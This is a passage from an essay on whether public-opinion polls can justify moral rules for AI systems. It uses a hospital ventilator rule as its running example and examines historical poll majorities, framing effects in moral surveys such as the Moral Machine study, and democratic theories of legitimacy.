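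A majority reported in a poll can also be a minority of the people interviewed. According to the Roper Center, an archive of American polls, 61 per cent disapproved in 1961 of the Freedom Riders, Black and white activists who rode buses together through the South to challenge segregation. But Gallup asked only the 67 per cent of its sample who could say something about who the riders were, so about 41 per cent of those interviewed said they disapproved.

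### Eight polls

The table gives eight results, with the questions shortened. The refugee polls come from Greene and Newport's *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* and Gallup's *Historical Review*.

| Date | Question | Result | What officials did | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1937 | Should Congress make lynching a federal crime? | 62% yes, 24% no | The Senate blocked a bill | Stood up well; Congress passed such a law in 2022 |
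| November 1938 | Do you approve of the Nazi treatment of Jews? | 94% disapproved | Roosevelt recalled his ambassador | Stood up well |
| November 1938 | Should more Jewish exiles come to live in the US? | 21% yes, 72% no | Congress kept its immigration quotas | Widely condemned |
| January 1939 | Should the US admit 10,000 refugee children? | 61% or 67% opposed, depending on the wording | A bill never reached a vote | Widely condemned |
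| September 1958 | Do you approve of interracial marriage? | 4% approved, 94% disapproved | Many states banned it until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1967 | 94% approved in 2021 |
| May–June 1961 | Do you approve of what the Freedom Riders are doing? | 22% approved, 61% disapproved (of the 67% asked) | The Supreme Court had ruled against segregation in interstate bus terminals | Widely admired |
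| August 1963 | How do you feel about the planned March on Washington? | 23% favourable, 60% unfavourable (of the 71% who had heard of it) | Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year | Widely admired |
| May 1965 | Do you side with the civil rights groups in Selma or with Alabama? | 48% with the groups, 21% with the state | Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August | Stood up well, though short of a majority |

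Some of these answers were not purely moral. Of the 60 per cent who viewed the March on Washington unfavourably, 18 points came from people who said it wouldn't accomplish anything. Gallup reports that 74 per cent thought in May 1964 that mass demonstrations hurt the cause of racial equality. Someone who wanted equality could have shared that judgement about tactics. The Civil Rights Act became law weeks later with the support of more than half of Americans, according to UConn Today's *The Civil Rights Act of 1964 Revisited*.

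In the table's most useful comparison, 94 per cent of Americans condemned the Nazi treatment of Jews in 1938, and the same share disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958. Hardly anyone today thinks both majorities were right, so near-unanimity does not guarantee that a moral view is correct.

If the jury theorem's conditions had held in 1958, a wrong majority of that size would have been practically impossible. Anyone who thinks the majority was wrong must accept that the conditions failed badly on that question. One such case refutes the claim that the conditions hold for moral questions in general, but the hospital can't infer from it how often they fail.

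The officials in the table have a mixed record too. A year after the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, only 20 per cent of Americans approved of such marriages. But 19 states still had bans in 1965, and the Senate did worse than the public on lynching. Following officials instead of the public would have produced better results on some of these questions and worse results on others.

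### Famous errors are a selected sample

People remember the 1939 poll on refugee children because its result now looks shameful, but they rarely discuss the large majorities who have always thought it wrong to rob a neighbour. A list of famous errors leaves out the cases majorities got right, so it can't show how often majorities are wrong.

Even within one period, people can disagree about which polls to emphasize. The Washington Examiner's *Why Did Gallup Omit Its Own Holocaust Poll?* objects to a museum exhibition that prominently displayed polls showing opposition to refugees. In its view, the exhibition used them to suggest that Roosevelt could do almost nothing to help.

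A fairer test would draw, say, 100 moral questions at random from an archive and ask a panel to answer them without seeing the old results. The proposer could then count how often the old majority agreed with the panel. She would have to leave out the questions that divided the panel, which are the ones most like the ventilator question. If 85 of the remaining majorities were right, she would have learned that majorities do well on questions that later became easy.

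The table suggests that a majority may be a poorer guide when the right answer would require sacrifice from its members and benefit other people. Americans condemned the Nazi persecution of Jews in the same week that 72 per cent opposed admitting more of its victims. Condemning the persecution required no sacrifice, but many believed that refugees would take their jobs at a time when, as Greene and Newport note, unemployment had reached 20 per cent. Greene and Newport also point to prejudice, since in April 1938 a majority had said that Europe's Jews were partly or entirely to blame for their own persecution. But the pattern is not a reliable rule, because in 1937 a mostly white public favoured a federal law against lynching.

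Greene and Newport also warn against hindsight. In 1938 nobody knew that persecution would become mass murder, which became Nazi policy only in 1941. A respondent who refused the exiles may have made a factual mistake about how much danger they were in as well as a moral mistake about what Americans owed them. The hospital could correct the factual mistake by giving residents better information, but that would not necessarily correct the moral one.

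### The people who bore the cost

Early national pollsters deliberately interviewed too few Black Americans, southerners and women. Carroll has no figures for Black respondents in 1958, when the series on interracial marriage began. In 1968, the first year with such figures, 56 per cent of Black respondents approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17 per cent of white respondents. Approval among white Americans first reached a majority in 1997.

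Black and white Americans also held very different opinions of the protests. In a 1966 poll in the Roper Center's archive, 85 per cent of white respondents said that civil rights demonstrations did more to hurt than help the advancement of Black Americans' rights. In a 1969 Newsweek poll, 70 per cent of Black respondents said that sit-ins, pickets and similar actions had helped.

Including more Black respondents would have made the polls fairer but would hardly have changed the majorities. If 11 per cent of a 1968 sample had been Black, overall approval of interracial marriage would have been about 21 per cent. Anyone seeking evidence of the right answer should therefore look at the groups separately. When the people a rule burdens reject it and everyone else supports it, the overall majority may exist only because the first group is small.

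The Jewish refugees had no place in an American sample at all, however carefully the pollster drew it.

### Slavery before polling

Slavery is the most common example of a majority that was wrong, but no one polled the public about it. The surviving evidence is mostly law, scripture and the writing of educated people, much of which accepts slavery. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, quotes Aristotle treating the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting, and a passage in Exodus on how severely an owner may beat a slave.

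People in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves periodically attacked it, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. But there was no lasting or successful moral campaign against it before the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s. The Sentience Institute reports that Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

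None of this shows what share of people thought slavery was right. Most people left no record of their opinions, and enslaved people had the least opportunity to leave one. In Jamaica under British rule, enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else, so a poll of all inhabitants might well have found a majority against slavery. In many societies, most free people may have approved of slavery, but this is an inference. There is much better evidence that lawmakers, churches and philosophers were wrong about slavery for centuries, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing the poll with a panel of experts.

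### Who decides that the old majority was wrong?

Suppose a critic says that the 1958 majority was wrong about interracial marriage because nearly all Americans approved of it by 2021, as Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports. She is using one majority to discredit another, and if majorities are poor evidence, the later one is poor evidence too. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) raises the same difficulty about abolition, asking how we can know that the change was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right.

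The critic can avoid part of this circle because she need not say which majority was right. If the question has a correct answer that does not change with opinion, then the 94 per cent who disapproved in 1958 and the 94 per cent who approved in 2021 cannot both have been right. Schamberger's comparison of countries works the same way.

A defender of majorities can reply in two ways. She can say that the questions were not really the same, since couples in 1958 faced prosecution in many states and some respondents may have disapproved out of concern for them. This is unlikely to explain much of the 94 per cent. She can also adopt moral conventionalism and say that each majority was right by the norms of its own time, but then a poll taken today will stop being a guide once the norms change.

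### Does opinion move towards the truth?

Huemer thinks the long record of moral change is evidence for moral truth. Societies have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting. These changes fit together, he argues, because they all express equal respect for persons. They have also continued in one direction for centuries and reached nearly every country. Genes could not have changed fast enough to cause them. Each change could have a separate explanation, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, but then it would be a coincidence that all the others happened too. Huemer concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct.

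He also describes how this could happen when most people's moral beliefs come from their culture. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers like him tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little, and the next reformers start from there.

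This may be a good defence of moral knowledge, but it gives a poll little support. Huemer says that the majority is usually behind its best critics and that the process has not finished. His argument would give the hospital more reason to follow the direction in which opinion is moving than its current level. In 1968 only 20 per cent of Americans approved of interracial marriage, but that was up from 4 per cent in 1958. In 1958, though, there was only one poll and so no trend to follow, and a proposer with a new question about AI will often be in the same position.

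American attitudes to admitting refugees have not clearly become more liberal, although Huemer finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Gallup's review found that 72 per cent disapproved of admitting more European refugees in 1946 and 57 per cent opposed relaxing the rules for Indochinese refugees in 1979. In 2015, a Quinnipiac poll found 53 per cent against admitting 10,000 Syrians. The one exception to this majority opposition in Gallup's own polls was in 1999, when 66 per cent supported a decision to bring in several hundred refugees from Kosovo.

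If people tend to discover that slavery is wrong, several societies should have independently produced successful movements against it. 80,000 Hours reports that only one movement succeeded, first in Britain and its empire and eventually everywhere else. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects its timing with the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the conditions for a small group to take up the cause in the late 1780s. Because the later agreement of nearly every country has a common cause, it is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate discoveries would be.

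Huemer could answer that scientific ideas also spread from a few places, and that nobody doubts the age of the Earth for that reason. But geologists in any country can repeat the measurements. To defend abolition in a similar way, he needs a reason other than its success to think that the change corrected an error.

### Movements as a means of correction

Anderson (2014) looks for that reason in how the change came about. *The Quest for Free Labor* argues that people can test moral principles through "experiments in living", in which they try living by a new arrangement and see how it works out. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour. Former slaves contested the terms, and their objections helped shape how people understood freedom. Anderson holds that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can take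 part in such experiments and in interpreting them.

Her approach reduces the circularity. If the later opinion formed after the enslaved and their supporters could challenge the owners, we have some reason to trust it over the earlier one, which formed largely without the people who had most to say against it. This reason is based on how the opinions formed and does not require assuming that slavery is wrong. Someone could still ask why including those people improves moral judgement, and the answer will probably involve a moral belief about whose interests count.

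The slave trader John Newton shows why movements may be necessary. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes a lecture by Anderson, says Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He knew the facts of the trade better than almost anyone, so more information would not have been enough to change his mind.

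A poll taken before such a challenge records opinions that nobody has tested in this way. If disabled patients and their families have not had a chance to argue about the ventilator rule, the survey may measure an assumption that most residents have never had to defend.

### Errors that nobody has noticed yet

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. Most other societies have done so, and there is no obvious reason why ours should be an exception. Many different practices might also be wrong, so the chance that at least one of them is can be high even if each seems fairly safe. If ten unrelated practices each have a 5 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, the chance that at least one of them is gravely wrong is about 40 per cent.

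Savulescu and colleagues note that future people may come to see the priority we give to humans over animals as a prejudice. Sparing humans over pets was the strongest preference the Moral Machine experiment found, and few respondents would have thought it controversial.

Williams's argument does not count against any particular rule, so the hospital can't reject its ventilator ranking merely because some unidentified practice is probably wrong. The argument is more troubling for a developer who adopts dozens of poll-based norms at once, since she should expect some of them to be mistaken but can't yet tell which. Williams recommends that a society stay flexible so that it can change its policies quickly when it discovers an error.

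A norm built into widely used software could make that harder. Neither Huemer nor Anderson makes this argument about AI, but it follows fairly naturally from their accounts, which depend on some people visibly departing from the prevailing norm. If every American registry office in 1958 had used the same software, and it had refused interracial couples because 94 per cent of the public disapproved, those couples could not have married even in the states that allowed it. Fewer people would have had married interracial couples as neighbours, whose example might have changed their minds. Later polls might have shown less change, and the developer would have taken them as confirmation of the rule.

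### What remains of the two grounds

This test shows that a large majority is not enough to defend a poll-based norm on epistemic grounds. The proposer also needs evidence about the particular question, and should be especially careful if the people the rule burdens are few, absent from the sample or opposed to the rule. A majority that includes many of those people and has persisted through serious public challenge is much better evidence than an untested majority of the same size.

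The democratic case survives, because it doesn't depend on the majority being right. But someone who wants the public to decide most things by vote would probably deny that 94 per cent of Americans could rightly forbid the others to marry, and she has to explain why. She also has to say what a vote among Americans could settle about refugees who had no part in it.

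## Test whether wording and format made the majority

One questionnaire can produce a majority that another would not. Suppose 56 per cent of residents favour ranking patients by recovery when the hospital describes the rule one way, but only 47 per cent do when it describes the same rule differently. The manager could announce that most residents support the rule or that most oppose it, depending on which version she sent out. This is a framing effect, in which wording, order or format changes people's answers to the same moral question.

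### Letting people refuse to choose

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to say which group would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format made people look keener on unequal treatment than they are. They recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, in samples that roughly matched each population, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They randomly assigned 1,129 to questions with two answers, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. There were eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's comparisons except humans against pets.

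When people had only two answers, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. When they had three, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

Bigman and Gray ran a second study to check whether people had liked the third answer only because it didn't mention killing. This time, 843 Americans could say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). The exception was legality, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

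The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of *Nature* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*). They agree that the method can affect the results, but argue that this applies to their critics' results too. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds more pleasant than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. They note that the less pleasant wording in the second study reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. That comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the second study also used a different sample.

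They also published new data from sliders that visitors to the site could set after thirteen dilemmas. Each comparison had a slider with one group at each end and equal treatment in the middle. The table compares the side that won in the dilemmas with the most common answer under the two methods that allowed people to choose equal treatment.

| Comparison | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray's first study, three answers | Moral Machine sliders |
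|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more lives | Save more lives | Save more lives |
| Age | Save the young | Treat equally | Save the young |
| Legality | Save the lawful | Treat equally | Save the lawful |
| Social status | Save higher status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Save the fit | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Save women | Treat equally | Treat equally |

The exchange settles the bottom three rows fairly well. Equality was the most common answer on status, fitness and gender under both methods that let people choose it, so a manufacturer can't defend a rule favouring women by saying that most people want one. The preference for saving more lives appeared under every method.

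The age question remains open. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment, while most of the 585,531 people in the slider data leaned towards the young. The slider data also have a weakness, because the site estimated each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among the sliders that people had moved, but people may have moved them only slightly. Awad and colleagues allow that people may not yet have formed a consistent preference.

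### How a question changes the answer

Forcing people to choose can turn a small group's preference into a majority. Awad and colleagues point out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, and that the preference for the young would have disappeared if millions had done so. But nearly all visitors would have had to ignore age for that to happen. If half of them always saved the young and the other half ignored age, sparing young and old equally often, three-quarters of decisions would spare the young, which is almost exactly the share the experiment found. Similarly, the 56 per cent of decisions that spared women could have come from 12 per cent of visitors who always saved women and 88 per cent who ignored gender.

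The order of cases matters because people compare each case with the ones before it. In the best-known trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reviews a study in which 94 per cent of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged that case first. Only 78 per cent found it acceptable after considering whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people approved in both orders, but in another study the paper reviews, the majority view changed with the order. When the most agreeable dilemmas came first, 32 per cent said it was wrong to divert the trolley, compared with 68 per cent when the least agreeable came first. Only 25 people saw each order, so the size of that reversal is uncertain.

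In a famous 1981 test of wording, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was favoured by 72 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman told a second group that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent favoured it.

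Pollsters have long known of a similar asymmetry between "forbid" and "allow". In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of a comparable sample said it should forbid them. The two answers mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. A hospital may therefore find more opposition if it asks whether its software should be allowed to consider a patient's age than if it asks whether this should be forbidden.

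Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies in which people's view of which of two acts was more moral could reverse depending on how they were asked. In a meta-analysis of 9,672 people, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, found that people are slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The effect was clearest in dilemmas that involve direct personal harm. A city where many residents answer a survey in their second language could therefore get a slightly different result if it translated the questionnaire into their first.

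### How large framing effects are

Famous examples tend to be extreme. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wording such as "lives saved" with negative wording such as "lives lost". The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. When different people saw each wording, the average d was 0.50, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

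That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates for the small studies with weak effects that were missing from the published record, d fell to 0.22. On a question that divides people almost evenly, a d of 0.50 is a difference of about 20 percentage points, and a d of 0.22 is about 9. The hospital's drop from 56 to 47 per cent is therefore an ordinary framing effect, even on the lower estimate.

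The effect was about as large for students as for other people, and about as large online as in person. It didn't differ significantly between scenarios that put lives at risk and other scenarios. But about 85 per cent of the results came from the disease problem or a close variant of it, so the average may not hold for every rule an AI developer might put to the public.

### Asking the same people again

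People may also change their answers to the same question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. The participants judged each dilemma twice, about a week apart. Depending on the dilemma, up to 20 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other.

*How stable are moral judgments* (2022), the researchers' summary, reports that the changes tended not to last when the same people judged the dilemmas a third time. People who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their answers. These findings suggest that the changes didn't come from people finding better reasons during the week, which would have made them less worrying.

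Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran a similar test with the kind of question researchers use to train AI systems. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. In the larger study, with 52 participants, people chose the same patient more than 99 per cent of the time when one patient had an obviously stronger claim. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time.

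Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since people took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern. People wavered most when, by their own standards, the two patients' claims were nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80 per cent of possible pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73 per cent for models of different people.

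One controversial pair had a majority of 52.9 per cent, and Boerstler and colleagues say the wavering makes it hard to be certain of that result. With only 52 participants, chance alone could easily have produced such a small lead. In a large sample, random wavering matters less than they imply. If 58 per cent of residents usually favour a rule, and each resident gives the opposite of their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, about 56 per cent will favour it on any given day. Wavering that is equally common on both sides makes a majority look smaller but does not reverse it. Loaded wording can reverse a majority because it pushes most of the people it affects in the same direction.

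### A checking procedure

The hospital can test for both problems before it adopts a rule. First, the manager should write out what the software would do in several cases, and ask supporters and opponents of the rule to agree on two descriptions that fit every case. One might say that the patients most likely to recover will get ventilators first, and the other that the patients least likely to recover will get them last. Otherwise, critics could reply that the two descriptions state different rules, which would make a change of answer reasonable.

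She then sends each description to a random half of her sample. Within each half, she varies which option comes first and whether agreeing means supporting the rule or opposing it. The second variation matters because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

Another random group should get the same question with "Make no distinction between these patients" and "I don't know" added as separate answers. The first is a moral position that competes with the rule, as equal treatment did in Bigman and Gray's study, while the second shows how many people have no opinion. The hospital should also interview a few hundred residents again after a week or two. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions when the stakes are high and the choice is difficult.

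The manager needs to define a stable majority in advance, or she will be tempted to keep the version she likes. A reasonable standard is that the same answer must exceed half of the responses by more than the margin of sampling error under every wording, order and format, and must win again in the repeat interviews. Anyone who answers that the hospital should make no distinction counts against the rule.

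Suppose 1,000 residents see each description, and 56 per cent favour ranking by recovery under the first but only 47 per cent under the second. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 percentage points between groups of this size, so the 9-point difference is almost certainly due to the wording. Under the manager's rule, the majority is not stable, and the hospital cannot say that most residents favour ranking by recovery. With only 100 residents in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about 7 points, and she could not have told whether the wording mattered.

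The average of the two figures, 51.5 per cent, depends on which descriptions she tested, and a third could move it below half. She would do better to show a new group both descriptions together, explain that they mean the same thing, and ask for a single answer. People who can see that the wording makes no difference to the patients have a chance to correct for its effect on their answers.

Many existing polls used only one wording, and a reader can't go back and try another on half the sample. But she can check whether the majority is large enough to remain after a typical framing effect. A majority below about 60 per cent is doubtful if a different wording would typically move answers by 9 points, and one below about 70 per cent is doubtful if it would move them by 20. A larger majority is less likely to depend on the wording, but it may still depend on an option being left out. In Bigman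 and Gray's study, the 87.7 per cent majority for saving women disappeared when people could choose equality. A company that selects the questions for its own survey can therefore influence the result without changing any answers.

### What an unstable majority does to the epistemic case

If the two descriptions mean the same thing and the question has a correct answer, the 56 per cent majority for the rule and the 53 per cent majority against it can't both be right. At least one of them followed the wording instead of the merits. The wording is a common influence on all respondents, so surveying more people doesn't reduce its effect.

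Demaree-Cotton defends moral judgement against this kind of worry. If 90 per cent of people approve of an action under one wording and 20 per cent under another, she reasons, a random person has a 70 per cent chance of answering differently when the wording changes. Across the studies in her review, most of which tested order, that chance averaged only about 20 per cent. She thinks moral judgements this stable are probably reliable enough to count as justified until someone produces evidence against them. She also expects smaller effects on everyday questions that people feel strongly about, because the experiments mostly used strange and difficult dilemmas.

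McDonald and colleagues reply that her review left out many published studies and that the difference between two groups' answers does not measure how many people the wording affects. Suppose the second description led 20 in every 100 residents to switch from supporting the ventilator rule to opposing it, and 11 to switch the other way. The totals would differ by only 9 points, although 31 in every 100 had changed their answers. Only a study that shows the same people both versions can reveal how many switched. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition without changing the intuition itself.

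Even if Demaree-Cotton is right, her defence suits individuals better than polls. A person whose judgement has an 80 per cent chance of staying the same when the question is reframed may have good reason to trust it. But a shift of 20 points turns a majority of 60 per cent into a minority of 40. A modest average effect is less reassuring when the vote is close, and proposers tend to consult the public on questions that divide it. Her point about strong feelings helps a proposer whose question is familiar to respondents, but it helps less with rules for AI systems that most people have never had to think about.

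Asking ethicists instead would not avoid the problem. Savulescu and colleagues treat framing effects as one reason not to take public preferences at face value, but add that philosophers' intuitions seem vulnerable too. In one dilemma from Demaree-Cotton's review, people judged whether a harmful act was morally equivalent to a harmful omission. Changing the order of the cases shifted the answers of philosophers with doctorates in ethics by 21 points and those of people outside universities by 11.

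### Whether there is an opinion to follow

Someone who wants the hospital to follow public opinion whether or not it is correct may not care that wording misleads people about ethics, but she still needs the public to have an opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse questioned whether it always does. He examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers changed as if a small group had firm opinions and everyone else was choosing at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes", since people gave them to satisfy an interviewer without holding a view.

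Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro were more hopeful in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words over about fifty years. On more than half of them, the overall percentages had not changed significantly. Where opinion did change, it usually moved in an understandable direction as events and information changed. They argued that individuals may waver, but their random changes cancel out in a large sample, leaving a fairly stable collective opinion.

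Both accounts could be true of the hospital's survey. Suppose 40 per cent of residents have firm opinions and 65 per cent of them favour ranking by recovery, which gives the rule 26 points of support. The other 60 per cent have no firm opinion. Under the first description they split evenly, which adds 30 points and brings the total to 56 per cent. Repeating the survey in the same words would give about 56 per cent every time, as Page and Shapiro would expect. Under the second description, only 35 per cent of the undecided residents favour the rule, which adds 21 points and brings the total to 47 per cent. That result would be just as stable. Repeating a question in the same words shows that random answers cancel out, but it can't show that a different wording would give the same majority.

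The manager could use the repeat interviews to estimate how residents with firm opinions divide, and in this example they clearly favour the rule. That would be useful to know, but a rule based only on their answers would ignore more than half the city. If residents are entitled to an equal say, those who are unsure are entitled to one too, and the hospital should give them time and information to make up their minds.

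Voters in a referendum usually know the official wording in advance and hear each side describe the proposal in its own terms before they vote, while a survey respondent typically sees one description and answers within seconds. This difference weakens the objection, which a defender of the poll might raise, that referendums also depend on wording and people rightly treat their results as binding.

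Instability causes different problems for the other two forms of the democratic ground. A resident who would permit the ranking under one description but refuse it under another has not clearly consented to it. A manager who only wants to know what residents will tolerate needs to predict how they will react when they learn what the software does, and they will probably learn it from a news report whose wording she won't control.

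## Ask whether a poll gives the public a fair say

Suppose 60 per cent of residents favour ranking patients by their chance of recovery, however the question is worded. A woman whose father has a poor chance of recovery thinks the rule is unjust. If the hospital defends the rule by saying that people are entitled to a fair say, it must explain why she should accept a result she opposed or was never asked about. Political philosophers ask the same question about laws.

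### Why a vote can bind the people who lose it

Some answers start from equality. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron observes that people often need a common policy while disagreeing about what it should be. A majority vote counts everyone's view and gives each the same weight, so it can settle the matter without implying that the losers are foolish.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano adds that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgement about justice is fallible and tends to reflect their own interests and experience. If the woman persuaded the hospital to ignore a fair vote, she would be putting her judgement above her neighbours'.

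Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that people who have more power than others over common decisions rank above them socially, and that an equal opportunity to influence those decisions prevents this inferiority. Having influence is different from getting what one wants. A king who always did what most of his subjects wanted would please them without giving them any power. Similarly, a company can match its product to a survey and still make every decision itself.

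Other philosophers think equal votes are not enough. Joshua Cohen argued in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that a decision is legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. Real discussions rarely end in agreement, so people vote. Habermas treats the vote as a pause in the discussion, which the losers can resume to try to persuade the majority. On this view, the hospital owes the woman its reasons for the ranking and a chance to answer them.

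### Seven conditions

These theories suggest a checklist for polls. Equality requires that everyone bound by a decision has a right to take part and that all answers count equally. People must know that their answers will affect the decision; otherwise they are only expressing an opinion. They also need some influence over the agenda, because whoever writes the questions can leave out options that might have won. Public justification requires discussion beforehand and someone accountable for the result. Finally, the losing side needs a way to reverse the decision, since the hope of doing so is part of their reason to accept it.

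The table compares four procedures in their usual forms.

| Condition | Opinion poll | Referendum | Election | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to take part | No; the pollster selects people | Yes, for eligible voters | Yes, for eligible voters | No; the organiser selects people |
| Equal weight | Roughly, if the sample is random | Yes | Roughly; constituencies can differ in size | Roughly, among those who attend |
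| Knowledge that the answer will count | Rarely | Yes, if the government is committed to the result | Yes | Only if the organiser commits in advance |
| Influence over the agenda | No | Sometimes, through petitions | Partly, through parties and candidates | Slight; members can question experts |
| Discussion | No | A public campaign | A campaign, then debate in parliament | Yes, with balanced briefings |
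| Someone answerable | Only whoever acts on the poll | Weakly; the government that carries it out | Yes, the winners | Only whoever acts on the result |
| A way to reverse it | Only if the sponsor asks again | Another vote | The next election | Only if the organiser asks again |

An ordinary poll comes close to meeting only one condition, equal weight. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) criticizes AI researchers for calling their work on voting and social choice "democratic" without taking democratic theory seriously. That criticism applies to Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging system, which counts every voter's model equally but does almost nothing to meet the other conditions.

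Referendums also fall short on some conditions, yet many people still regard their results as binding. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution, but in many countries only the government or parliament can call a referendum. The checklist therefore can't be used to pass or fail a procedure, but it does show what the hospital would have to add before someone on the losing side had good reason to accept the result.

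### The case for polls

George Gallup and Saul Rae made the classic democratic case for polling in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940). They argued that elections are infrequent and reveal little about voters' views on particular policies, so politicians rely on newspapers and pressure groups that claim to speak for the public. A poll, which Gallup called a "sampling referendum", lets officials check those claims. His early samples fell short of this ideal because they included too few women, southerners and Black Americans.

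In *The Citizen as Respondent*, Verba (1996) gives a more careful defence based on unequal participation. Officials cannot consider citizens' needs equally if they hear from only some citizens, and they hear mostly from people with money, education and practice at making a case. About 90 per cent of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5 per cent of workers with a high-school education and lower-status jobs.

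For example, recipients of welfare for poor families were more than twice as likely as recipients of Social Security, the public pension scheme, to report serious problems meeting basic needs for food, housing and health. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their programme. A poll of a random sample reaches both groups. The Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* extends the argument to elections, because the gap in turnout between rich and poor is wider in the United States than in most Western democracies.

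Some people are silent because they lack resources and others because they care less, so Verba does not think every silence needs correcting. The strongest opponents of abortion had less money and education than the strongest supporters of abortion rights, but 58 per cent of their political activity concerned abortion, compared with 11 per cent of the supporters'. Verba thinks officials may reasonably give such strong feelings extra weight. If so, a poll that counts everyone equally may still be unfair, because it gives a healthy resident's passing opinion the same weight as the opinion of a patient who needs a ventilator.

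His argument also relies on people agreeing to answer. By the time he wrote, refusals in the best American academic surveys had risen from below 10 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent. The Pew Research Center's telephone polls had a response rate of only 6 per cent by 2018. When so few people answer, they largely select themselves, which brings back the bias that random sampling was meant to remove. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the population's age, sex and education, but they cannot be sure that the people who answer think like those who don't.

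Even Verba rejects "government by survey". Pollsters choose the questions, polls cost money that poor groups lack, and many answers repeat what people have heard from politicians and the media. The American Prospect reports that political scientists such as V. O. Key and Giovanni Sartori compared the interaction of television and polling to an "echo chamber". Verba most trusts what people report about their own needs, circumstances and values. The hospital could therefore use a survey to find out how many residents fear that doctors will neglect them because of a disability, but it would have less reason to rely on residents' first reaction to a ranking formula.

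### Three criticisms

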